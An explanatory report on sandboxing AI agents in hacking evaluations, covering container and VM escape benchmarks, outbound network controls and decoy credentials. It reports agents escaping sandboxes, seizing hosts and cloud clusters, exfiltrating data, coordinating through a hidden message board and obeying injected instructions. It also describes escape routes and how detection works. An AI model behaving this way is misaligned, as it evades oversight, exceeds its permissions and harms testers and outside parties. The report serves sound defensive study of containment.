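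A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software on the host simulates the hardware beneath it. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only that virtual machine, and needs a second flaw, in the simulation software, to reach the host. A kernel flaw therefore exposes one run if every run has its own virtual machine, but fifty if fifty containers share a host's kernel.

Some products fall in between. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's kernel, so the agent's requests don't go straight to the host. Firecracker creates very small virtual machines, often called microVMs, with only a few simulated devices, which leaves less code for an agent to attack.

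Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the host. OpenAI reports that on 19 July its agents used a recently published flaw in the host's Linux kernel to get from one of the package service's containers to full control of the host. Agents also gained administrator control of a cloud cluster that day and created public entry points that could have let internet traffic reach part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure.

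Testers can choose the type of isolation for each evaluation. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes plugins that AISI released in August 2025 for Inspect, its open-source evaluation software. One plugin creates ordinary containers, another manages large groups of them, and a third creates virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI's accompanying protocol rates isolation separately for the tools an agent has, the host and the network. An evaluation can be well isolated in one of these areas and poorly isolated in another. In AISI's own July incident, for example, the agents were in virtual machines but had open internet access.

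Inspect and the model run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends in the commands that the model requests. An agent that takes over its sandbox therefore does not automatically control the program testing it. AISI acknowledges that a future agent might attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and says it is considering defences. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the plugins.

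### How well models escape from containers

In March 2026, researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether models can break out of containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each with a deliberately planted, known weakness. Some weaknesses are misconfigurations, such as a container with far more privileges than it needs, and others are published flaws in container software or the Linux kernel. An expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 (under 10 minutes' work for a specialist) to 5 (one to two hours), and two more experts rated them independently, with substantial agreement.

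A test of whether agents can escape a container must still contain the ones that succeed. Marchand and colleagues used a nested sandbox, in which each container sits inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities. They hid the flag in the virtual machine's files, so an agent that reads it has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine. Inspect runs outside the virtual machine.

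Models found four unintended routes to the flag during development. Two used default login credentials that the researchers had left on the virtual machine. In the other two, the model exploited a different kernel flaw from the one the task was meant to test. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first results, reasonably concludes that even security-conscious teams can leave gaps in the set-up.

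The agents were told that they were in a container and should escape, but not which weakness it had. Each model made five attempts at each task. The first models had up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), while those added later had up to 100 million. The scores below are percentages of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
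|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
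| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

Among the first models, the strongest escaped every time at levels 1 and 2, which consist mostly of misconfigurations. They succeeded in about two in five attempts at level 3 and almost never above it. Those results gave testers some reason to trust careful configuration and installing updates promptly, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, later solved every task at least once.

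The agent's 84% average probably understates its ability, because in all 14 failed attempts it crashed its own sandbox while attacking it and could not continue. The public tasks are therefore of little use for measuring later models. Anthropic described one of these, Claude Mythos 5.1, as having the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released.

The table makes progress look faster than it was, because the newer models had forty times as many tokens. Across all the tasks, each tenfold increase in tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. On a single task, though, an agent may make no progress for a long time and then suddenly succeed. In the longer runs, success on the harder tasks levelled off, but Marchand and colleagues attribute much of that to crashes. Many of the original attempts cost about a dollar, so an agent or an attacker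 can afford to make many of them.

What an agent already knows also matters. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled. With similar hints, GPT-5 worked faster at small budgets but gained little at larger ones. In OpenAI's July tests, agents shared attack methods on a message board, which could have helped later agents in the same way. If agents in different runs can communicate, scores from agents working alone may understate the risk.

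These scores don't measure how likely an agent is to escape from a well-maintained container. The researchers planted the weaknesses, told the agents to escape and left out any monitoring that might have stopped them. In one task from a different benchmark, Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from a default container with no planted weakness. That is a single result from a 2025 model, and newer models are much better at finding flaws themselves. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system when a user directed it to.

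Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat ordinary Docker containers, the most common kind, as insufficient by default. They also cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use virtual machines at a minimum, with containers inside them to remove unnecessary privileges.

### Virtual machines can fail too

Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits, tested a common type of Linux virtual machine in 2026. According to CyberInsider, he gave a GPT 5.6-Cyber agent access to the machine and told it to break out and read a flag file on the host. The agent could download software, study source code and build its own tools.

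In a security test, an AI agent repeatedly escaped from its virtual machine. According to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*, the agent first used a known flaw that the host had not yet been updated to fix. After an update, it escaped through the networking software by combining a known flaw with one that nobody had catalogued. After another update, it used three previously unknown flaws along with one whose fix had not yet reached that version of Linux. The agent worked for hours at a time, and Fame Systems reports that Dinaburg gave only minor help, such as restarting the host when the agent crashed it.

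Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid $250,000 for the first flaw, known as Januscape, which allowed an untrusted virtual machine to take control of its host. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* adds that it worked on both Intel and AMD processors and could bring down every virtual machine on a host. Updating promptly would have closed that route, but it did not stop the agent's later escapes.

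In April, Calif's *MAD Bugs* had already reported that human experts had used AI models to find an escape from related software. Dinaburg's agent needed much less human help, but the targets were different, so the two cases are only weak evidence of how quickly agents are improving.

Dinaburg's title, "VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents", is stronger than his evidence. He tested one kind of general-purpose virtual machine, and Trail of Bits recommends Firecracker, which also creates virtual machines. That advice is sensible because Firecracker leaves out many of the simulated devices that an agent might attack. But Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of Linux where Januscape was found, so an agent could still attack that. The test shows that a capable agent can escape from an up-to-date virtual machine, but not how often one would.

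### What happened in real evaluations

OpenAI gave each run its own container inside a virtual machine and controlled its network access separately. The network controls still worked after agents took over their virtual machines on 9 July, as layered defenses should, but they did not cover the indirect route through the package service.

Anthropic's internal record looks better. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent evaluations of unreleased models, including both hacking and other tests, and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox software. It did find that models had used several misconfigurations, but none of these led to an outside system being compromised.

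This result fits the benchmark's finding that misconfigurations are the easiest way out. It is weaker evidence that the boundary itself is strong, because few agents may have attacked it seriously, and the monitors could have missed some that did. It also covers only runs inside Anthropic's own sandbox software, not the outside environments where the company's July incidents happened.

Both companies have since strengthened their sandboxes. On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload on the affected research platform to use a microVM. In the longer term, it plans to require virtual machines for all high-risk or untrusted code that its models run. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to "more robust isolation" and had unreleased models attack the virtualisation software so that it could fix the vulnerabilities they found.

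OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can reach from their sandboxes. This may be at least as important as putting the agents' own code in virtual machines. The container that agents escaped from on 19 July belonged to the package service, so using virtual machines only for the agents' code would have left that weakness in place.

### The cost of stronger isolation

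Containers are popular partly because they need few computing resources. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each agent's container used about 50 megabytes of memory when idle and 200 at its peak. At that rate, 512 of them would fit in 5% of a large server's memory.

Virtual machines need more memory than containers and take longer to start, but the difference has shrunk. Firecracker starts a lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandbox system of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, rates microVMs as isolating code as well as full virtual machines do, with less overhead. DeepSeek uses both microVMs and containers heavily, which suggests that microVMs are practical at scale.

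*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slows sequential file reads by 20–40%. Neither delay made a meaningful difference, because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model, which took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

Start-up time matters less the longer the task is. In a ten-hour hacking run, a third of a second is about one part in 100,000. The delay is a much bigger burden when a developer trains a model on millions of tiny tasks. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of Python code that finishes in 50 milliseconds, where even an ordinary container can be disproportionately slow. High-risk evaluations tend to be long, so speed is a poor reason to run them in plain containers.

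Stronger isolation should not distort most results much either. A virtual machine can use whichever kernel a task needs, including an old one with a flaw that the agent is supposed to find. gVisor is more likely to distort results because some build tools do not work properly with its substitute kernel. An agent might then fail a task because of the sandbox, and the tester could mistake this for a lack of ability.

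### Testing a sandbox with the model itself

Evaluators can test whether a sandbox will contain a model by asking the model to break out. Anthropic now asks outside testers to do this before an evaluation. The model first inspects the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet connection, and ideally it sits inside a second sandbox.

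The second sandbox needs to be expendable. In the longer SandboxEscapeBench runs, Marchand and colleagues counted 75 failed attempts in which the agent had broken its environment. In 18 of these, the outer virtual machine stopped responding. Testers should therefore keep anything important off that machine, and probably off its host. They should also investigate crashes, because software that automatically restarts a crashed sandbox may give an agent another chance to attack it.

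An escape shows that the sandbox has a weakness, which the tester can then fix, but a failure to escape shows only that this model, with this budget, found nothing. Five failed attempts are very little evidence, because for tasks that a model never solved in five tries, the benchmark's 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0 to 43%.

More attempts narrow the range of plausible escape rates, but only slowly. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the escape rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is 1% for 300 attempts. At that rate, an evaluation with 10,000 runs would have about 100 escapes. The actual rate may be far lower, particularly if the agents are not trying to escape, but the test alone cannot establish this.

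The calculation also assumes that the evaluation will resemble the test. A larger token budget or a newer model can turn failure into success. Someone may also publish a kernel flaw the day after the test, and the OpenAI agents used a recent one on 19 July. This is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the model, budget or software changes.

A model may also fail because it stops trying. GPT-5.2 scored 27% on SandboxEscapeBench, compared with 49% for the older GPT-5. It gave up before using its full budget in 92% of its failed attempts, and in many attempts its output included a statement that it could not continue without further authorisation. A differently worded prompt might have raised its score. Testers should read the transcripts of failed escapes to check that the agent made a serious attempt, and should not take a refusal as evidence that the sandbox works.

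The test also has to include everything the agent will be able to reach during the evaluation. Testing only OpenAI's containers and virtual machines would have missed the package service.

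## What can outbound network controls stop?

An agent that cannot break out of its sandbox can still use whatever connections the sandbox has. Testers can restrict the sandbox to reaching only the model, let it reach the whole internet while they keep a log, or choose something in between.

### From a sealed sandbox to the open internet

Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked outside testers to default to the strictest arrangement, a sandbox with no internet access whose only outside connection is to the model's API, the interface through which software sends the model text and receives its replies. The sandbox needs that connection only when the agent's own software runs inside it, so testers can remove it when they use software such as AISI's Inspect, which runs outside.

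Even one permitted connection can leak data. Anthropic learned this from Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs code in a virtual machine and lets that code contact only approved addresses. An outsider reported an attack in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read the user's other files and uploaded them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's API. The proxy, a program that checks and relays outgoing traffic, let the upload through because it checked only the destination, which was an approved address. A tester who permits access to the model's API should therefore permit only the API function that returns the model's replies, and only with the key issued for that run.

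Many tasks also need software that is not in the sandbox. A tester can keep copies of packages on an internal server so that agents can install them without contacting public registries. If the tester fills the server beforehand and then disconnects it from the internet, agents can get only the chosen packages, although they may still attack the server or leave files on it for other agents. If the server fetches missing packages on request, it needs its own internet connection, and an agent that takes over the server gets that connection too. The disconnected server takes more preparation, and missing packages can lead agents to probe their surroundings. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to do this when expected tools or internet access were missing or not working.

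A cache of saved web pages lets an agent read without sending anything out. The agent might find answers to its task or leaked passwords there, but it has nowhere to use the passwords. This holds only if the pages are saved copies. OpenAI's web cache also passed live requests to the internet under central controls, and on 26 May agents used it to write to outside sites. They found six leaked Hugging Face credentials, saved files to Hugging Face and set up a small program there that relayed requests to other addresses. The relay carried a Google search 50 minutes after the first write. Blocking the usual kinds of write request would not have been enough, because the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over accepted edits through ordinary page requests.

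A list of approved destinations lets live traffic through to named sites. Anthropic now suggests treating such a list as a "capability grant" rather than a filter, because an agent can use every function that an approved site offers. GitHub, for example, lets users download tools, but it also lets them open accounts, publish code and write to strangers, and AISI's agents did all of these. To allow some functions and block others, a proxy has to read the whole request. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it, check it and encrypt it again. Anthropic's fix for Cowork uses a proxy of this kind, which now passes requests to the API only if they carry the session's own token and rejects those that would make the API fetch something from elsewhere.

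This kind of filtering requires more custom software, which can have its own flaws. Anthropic says that the virtual machine software and gVisor have been reliable across its products, and that the part that failed was its own custom proxy.

Open access with logging blocks nothing, and the log helps only afterwards. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July. AISI had noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network that an agent was using to get around restrictions on GitHub. Tor hides the final destination from whoever is logging the traffic, so a list of contacted addresses would have been of limited use.

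Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate the risk. But the danger of allowing access may be growing. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

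### How a package service became a way out

OpenAI's hacking tests were near the strict end of this range. The agents had no direct internet access and got their software from the package service, which OpenAI had set up to reduce contact with outside registries and make installation more reliable. But the service could reach the internet, so the agents had a transitive path, an indirect way out through a permitted service that has wider access.

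The service was supposed to fetch only software packages. Agents found flaws that let them send other requests through it, and the network controls allowed these requests because they came from an approved machine. On 26 May, agents reached outside sites this way. By 12 June, they had also reached an internal interface that only the service was meant to contact. A path through an approved machine can therefore lead further into the tester's own systems as well as out of them.

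OpenAI's repairs in early July show how hard it is to close such a path one flaw at a time. Engineers blocked the flaws they had found, limited the kinds of request agents could make, and removed the shared login from new runs. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service less than 47 hours after it came online.

They also rebuilt their message board, this time writing messages in folder names instead of files. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. Each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes did not isolate the agents from each other because they could all write to the same server.

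Many workloads shared one login, which made the earlier attacks easier because a method of abusing it that worked for one agent worked for all of them. In late June, agents combined the login with a flaw in the service to make themselves administrators. Sharing a login also makes the defenders' work harder, because the login alone does not identify which run made a request, and cancelling it for one run cuts off all the others.

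### What an inventory has to cover

A tester needs to list each service an agent is permitted to contact, everything the agent could reach by taking over that service, everything it could reach from those systems, and so on. A list of only the addresses that OpenAI's agents could contact directly would have looked reassuringly short. Suppose a sandbox can contact three services, each of those can contact five other systems, and each of these can contact five more. If none overlap, the agent has 3 direct connections but might be able to reach 93 systems (3 + 15 + 75). An internet connection on any of the 93 is a potential way out.

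Network connections are only part of the inventory, because a service may also hold credentials for other systems. On 19 July, agents took tokens from a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's central store. These included master keys for the package service and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. A network diagram would not have shown that an attack on the package service could expose these secrets.

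Anything an agent can write and another system later reads is also a connection. The doctored test program that agents planted in the package service would have run on any machine that loaded it. Files can also connect runs days apart. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the service's storage. They used it to become administrators without breaking in again. The inventory therefore has to include what previous runs left behind, and the safest course is to erase a shared service's storage between evaluations.

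Such a list is unlikely to be accurate if compiled by hand, and it goes out of date whenever someone changes the network. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to search for gaps. In July, AISI described a similar exercise that used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform.

### Closing the indirect routes

OpenAI's new design assumes that agents could take over a sandbox, a service or an entire cluster of machines. It bars high-risk workloads from accessing the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a web cache that specific workflows need. OpenAI enforces this ban with two separate controls, one at the sandbox and another across the wider cluster.

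The events of 9 July support putting controls outside the sandbox. The agent that took over its virtual machine could probably have switched off any filter inside the machine, but not the outbound controls that blocked it. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in Cowork, where two of the six main isolation mechanisms run outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive a kernel takeover.

The repaired Cowork proxy, however, runs inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. This is reasonable for an office product whose main danger is a malicious file. In a hacking test, a proxy inside the sandbox would be within the agent's reach. A tester could do the same check outside the sandbox by giving each run its own network address and key.

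Two layers of network control offer little protection if an agent can change the rules. On 19 July, agents used OpenAI's own cloud credentials to open public entry points into its infrastructure, which a filter on outgoing connections is not designed to prevent. OpenAI blocked new entry points of this kind the next day and is adding controls to stop workloads, or services they have compromised, from changing their own boundaries. The permission to change network rules should belong to an account whose credentials are not stored on any system in the inventory.

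If each run has its own short-lived credential instead of a shared login, the tester can trace a request to a run, cancel that run's access alone and let the credential expire when the run ends. By contrast, on 9 July OpenAI's rebuilt service issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, far longer than any run would need. Separate credentials mainly help to limit the damage and find the run responsible. They would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI had already removed the shared login from new runs and agents got out anyway.

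Other secrets should stay outside the sandbox. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so filters looking for suspicious instructions had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the file out of reach.

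An agent can often use a secret without having it, because a program outside the sandbox can attach the real key to approved requests as they pass through. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which can expire or be cancelled separately. These measures don't protect secrets that other people have leaked. On 10 July, an OpenAI agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Only blocking the agent's access to Hugging Face could have made them useless.

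Anthropic has made several of these changes on its own machines. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, its internal services must verify each other's identity, and it has retired some shared services. Most of this work came before the July disclosures, but it did not protect tests run in Irregular's environments.

### Red Hat's staged test

In July 2026, the software company Red Hat published a small test that separates the effect of isolation from that of network control. Red Hat set up three copies of the same coding agent. The first ran in a microVM with no filter on outgoing traffic. The second ran in an ordinary container with OpenShell, an NVIDIA tool that includes an outbound proxy, set to allow connections only to the model. The third had both the microVM and OpenShell.

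In the scenario, a code change contained hidden instructions telling the agent to collect its environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys) and send them to another server. Red Hat's staff ran the command themselves in each copy, rather than waiting to see whether the model would obey, and checked whether the data arrived. They then tried to exploit a published Linux kernel flaw that lets a program in one container alter files that other containers are using.

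| Staged attack | MicroVM only | Outbound proxy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to another server | Data left | Blocked | Blocked |
| Altering another container's files | Contained | Succeeded | Contained |

Running the command directly was fair, because it tests the network control on the assumption that the model has already failed. OpenShell shares a kernel with the agent it restricts, so Red Hat points out that an attack similar to the kernel attack could in theory alter the proxy. This is another reason to put at least one network control on a different machine from the agent.

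The result for stolen data is less informative than it looks in the table. A microVM does not filter traffic, so the leak was almost certain. The proxy only had to refuse one plain request to an address that was not on its list. Red Hat did not try to send data through the permitted connection, as happened in the Cowork case, or attack the proxy, and no agent was free to look for another route. Red Hat also sells the microVM product and was arguing for using the two together. The test is good evidence that the two measures stop different things, but it provides very little evidence of how often a proxy would stop a capable agent.

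Incidents at OpenAI and AISI provide some evidence from agents that were really trying to get out. In the one case OpenAI describes in detail, its direct block worked, but the agent then found a way around it. AISI's incident happened in its cyber ranges, the only evaluations where it did not already have fine-grained network controls. This is what one would expect if the controls work, but the comparison is weak because the tests differed in other ways and AISI was still checking older evaluations for similar behaviour. Measuring the effect properly would mean giving the same agents the same tasks under several network arrangements and counting how often they got out.

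### AISI's new policy

Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents "without any form of network sandboxing at all". AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It is now building fine-grained controls into its cyber ranges while trying to keep the ranges realistic. Staff must also justify internet access each time instead of treating it as the default. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

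The agents needed to download tools, and GitHub, an obvious place to get them, was also where they did much of the harm. Blocking the whole site would prevent that harm but also block the downloads. A proxy could instead let agents fetch public files but refuse any request that creates an account or uses a login the tester did not issue. This would have stopped the malicious code submission and the fake reviewers, but not necessarily the messages sent through other services. Blocking those would also require a list of approved destinations.

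Anthropic sets a more demanding condition for its unreleased models. When a test needs the internet, the company works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. This condition seems better, provided that someone tests the detection first, because even a sound written justification doesn't ensure that anyone can stop the agent.

### Which barriers held?

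| Barrier | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on direct internet access | Refused an agent that controlled its virtual machine | Held, but the agent went around it |
| OpenAI's package service | Agents exploited it before and after the rebuild | Failed |
| OpenAI's web cache controls | Agents wrote to Hugging Face | Failed |
| OpenAI's cloud network boundary | Agents created public entry points | Failed |
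| Network isolation in Irregular's tests | The connection was open | Not in place |
| AISI's virtual machines | No agent tried to break out | Not tried |

In each of the failures at OpenAI, a system communicated across the boundary for a legitimate purpose, and agents used it for something else. Simply blocking direct traffic worked better, but one recorded success is weak evidence, especially since the agent had an easier route available.

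Irregular's case needed the simplest remedy. In the scenario where the fictional company's name clashed with a real one's, Irregular's prompt gave the agents the internal addresses of their target, so Irregular already had the list of permitted destinations. A firewall that enforced this list would have kept the agents away from the real company.

Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. They may well be right about environments with many connected services, where an agent needs only one overlooked flaw. But none of the 2026 incidents described here happened under the strictest arrangement, a sandbox whose only working connection is to the model's API. That may be because the arrangement works or because few testers used it. With this arrangement, the tester often has to check only a single service with a single permitted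 function, which is much easier than checking a package server with internet access.

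## Do canary data and honeytokens catch AI agents?

A network barrier can fail without anyone noticing. An agent that takes over a package server sends its traffic from an approved machine, and a connection that someone left open raises no alarm. A honeytoken, which security engineers also call a canary, is meant to reveal such failures. It is a decoy, such as a fake password or file, that has no legitimate use and raises an alert when accessed.

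Decoys differ in what triggers them. A decoy credential looks like a working password or access key but opens nothing of value, and it triggers an alert when somebody tries to use it. A decoy file or a decoy machine (a honeypot) can trigger an alert earlier, when somebody opens the file or connects to the machine. A callback address is a web address that the tester controls and mentions only in a private note, so a request to it means that someone has read the note and can reach the address. Callback addresses are especially useful for testing containment, because an agent in a sealed sandbox could not send the request.

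"Canary" also means a marker string that reveals leaks of test data. Benchmark creators put a long random string in every file of a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. AI developers can search for the string and keep those files out of their training data. If a finished model can complete the string from its first few characters, the files almost certainly got into its training anyway, since a 128-bit random string has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Developers usually discover this long after the leak, so benchmark markers don't help stop a run.

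Marker strings can also track what happens within a run. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique string into material that agents read and followed it through 950 runs with five models, from when an agent first saw it to when an agent acted on it. A tester could similarly give every run its own flag. If an agent submitted another run's flag, the tester would know that the two runs had exchanged information, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service.

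### From a stolen key to an alert

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent has got into a particular machine. The tester creates a cloud account with no permissions, generates an access key for it, and records which machine will hold the key. The tester puts the key in a settings file on that machine, where an intruder would look. The agent gets in, finds the key and tries it, perhaps only to learn what it opens. The cloud provider recognises the key, refuses the request and logs the attempt. A program monitoring the log for that key then sends an alert naming the machine.

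OpenAI's agents tried out the credentials they found. According to OpenAI, the agent that posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on the message board first confirmed that the accounts had write access. If one of the 14 had been a decoy, that check would have triggered an alert. But only Hugging Face, the victim, could have seen the attempt, so the alert would have gone there instead of to the tester.

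A system can cut off an attacker very quickly once a decoy detects the intrusion. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, timed this in a small cloud laboratory with OpenCanary, an open-source decoy server. In a single measurement, the system withdrew the attacker's access within 13 milliseconds of the server logging the attacker's login. It refused the attacker's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, while a legitimate user completed all 100 of its requests. Agents took much longer to take the bait in another trial, where three of them used a fake key 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. A tester who relies on a cloud provider's log must also wait for the entry to arrive, and should time the whole process before depending on it.

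Decoys can have a low false-alarm rate because they have no legitimate use. Most other security checks have to distinguish legitimate use from misuse. Suppose an agent escapes in 5 of 10,000 runs, and a decoy and another check both catch all five. If harmless activity sets off the decoy in 1 run in 10,000, five of its six alerts are genuine. If the other check wrongly flags 1% of runs, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only about one alert in 21 is genuine.

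Backup programs, security scanners, curious staff and well-behaved AI agents can all set off a decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the decoy key, used that instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends a limited and reversible response, such as withdrawing one client's access for 15 minutes. For a test run, a sensible equivalent would be to pause it and save its state, so that a false alarm would delay the result without losing it.

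### Trials with human attackers

The best evidence that decoys work comes from experiments on people. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a series of US government experiments with professional red teamers, who attack networks to test them. In the first, 19% of the machines on a three-person team's part of the network were decoys. The team did not know about the decoys and launched 83% of its attacks against them. When attacks failed, the team was more likely to blame its own skills or tools than to suspect the machines.

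A larger trial, the Tularosa Study, had more than 130 participants. According to *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, an analysis of that trial, the experimenters controlled whether decoys were present and whether participants were told about them. When decoys were present, every participant triggered one before exploiting a real machine.

That network had 50 decoys alongside 50 real machines, so a participant was very unlikely to miss them all. The participants also had little time and faced no live defenders, which may have made them less careful. When the original team of three received the decoy system's user guide, it avoided detection, but it had to use slower, older methods and stop sending traffic over the network. Ferguson-Walter counts this as a partial success for the defenders. It would also be one for an evaluator if the agent ran out of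 time, but some hacking runs last more than a day.

### Tracebit's trials with AI agents

Tracebit, which sells decoys and so has an interest in the answer, has published three trials with AI agents. In *deception vs autonomous ai attackers*, the company calls such agents an existential threat to its business.

In June, Tracebit (2026) reported on 951 attack runs in which ten frontier models tried to take over a live account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator control. In 95.9% of runs, decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded. The median warning came 8 minutes before the agent's first critical action. That is enough time for an automatic shutdown, but a person who has to read the logs first could easily take longer.

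A smaller study in July, Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), tested a decoy that was also meant to stop the attack. It covers 152 runs by five models in an account with about 300 resources and ten planted ways to attack it. In some runs, the account contained one decoy secret with a short text designed to trigger the model's own safety refusals. Without the decoy, 91% of runs completed at least one attack. With it, 15% did, and all of those runs also set off the decoy's alert. But the prompt told agents to explore the account fully, which made them likely to read every secret they could find, and an agent with a narrower goal might never read the decoy.

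The most recent study, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), covers 773 assessments of seven models. Every account contained ordinary decoys. Tracebit then added nine kinds of text trap, such as misleading documents and slow services that led nowhere, first one at a time and then all together. Within the two-hour limit, 70 of 71 runs without the traps reached at least one objective, compared with 13 of 70 runs with all nine.

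Eight of those 13 runs came from OpenAI's Astra, which succeeded in 8 of its 10 attempts. The traps still increased its average run time from 9 minutes to 81. Four other models did not reach an objective in any of their 40 attempts. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, which is a problem for evaluators because they mostly test the newest models.

The October study measured how much the traps slowed and diverted agents, so it provides little evidence of how often decoys detect them. One of its diagrams labels the runs without text traps as undetected, even though those accounts contained ordinary decoys. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in refusals, blocks by the model's provider or technical faults, which is reasonable because counting them as successful defence would have overstated the product's effectiveness. Each model had only about ten runs per condition, so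 the results for individual models are rough.

### Independent tests

Independent studies offer better comparisons, although some are much smaller. Ghifiardi built a mock records service with a real weakness, a debugging page that leaked a working key. Ghifiardi first placed the decoys elsewhere on the service, and an agent using a small local model ignored all of them. It took the leaked key and exported the protected records in six requests, so it had no reason to explore further.

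Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the place where the agent was going to look, and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model:

| Version of the service | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the agent lost its access |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak accounted for all of the measurable prevention, while the decoy identified the attacker. Studies that compare decoys with no defence at all cannot separate these two effects. But the task told the agent where to find the debugging page, so 19 out of 20 is close to the best result a decoy could achieve.

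*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used stronger attackers. Before each attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code and planned decoy pages, false entry points and fake credentials for it. A router monitored incoming requests and, once it had confirmed that a client was an attacker, sent all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

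On 40 tasks based on known web vulnerabilities, this defense reduced real compromises by Opus 4.8 from 26 to 5. The researchers also tested ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. Its real compromises fell from 20 to 0 on the same tasks, though only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, they fell from 15 to 0. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, or 20 to 27 seconds. In many of these runs, ARTEX then successfully attacked the copy.

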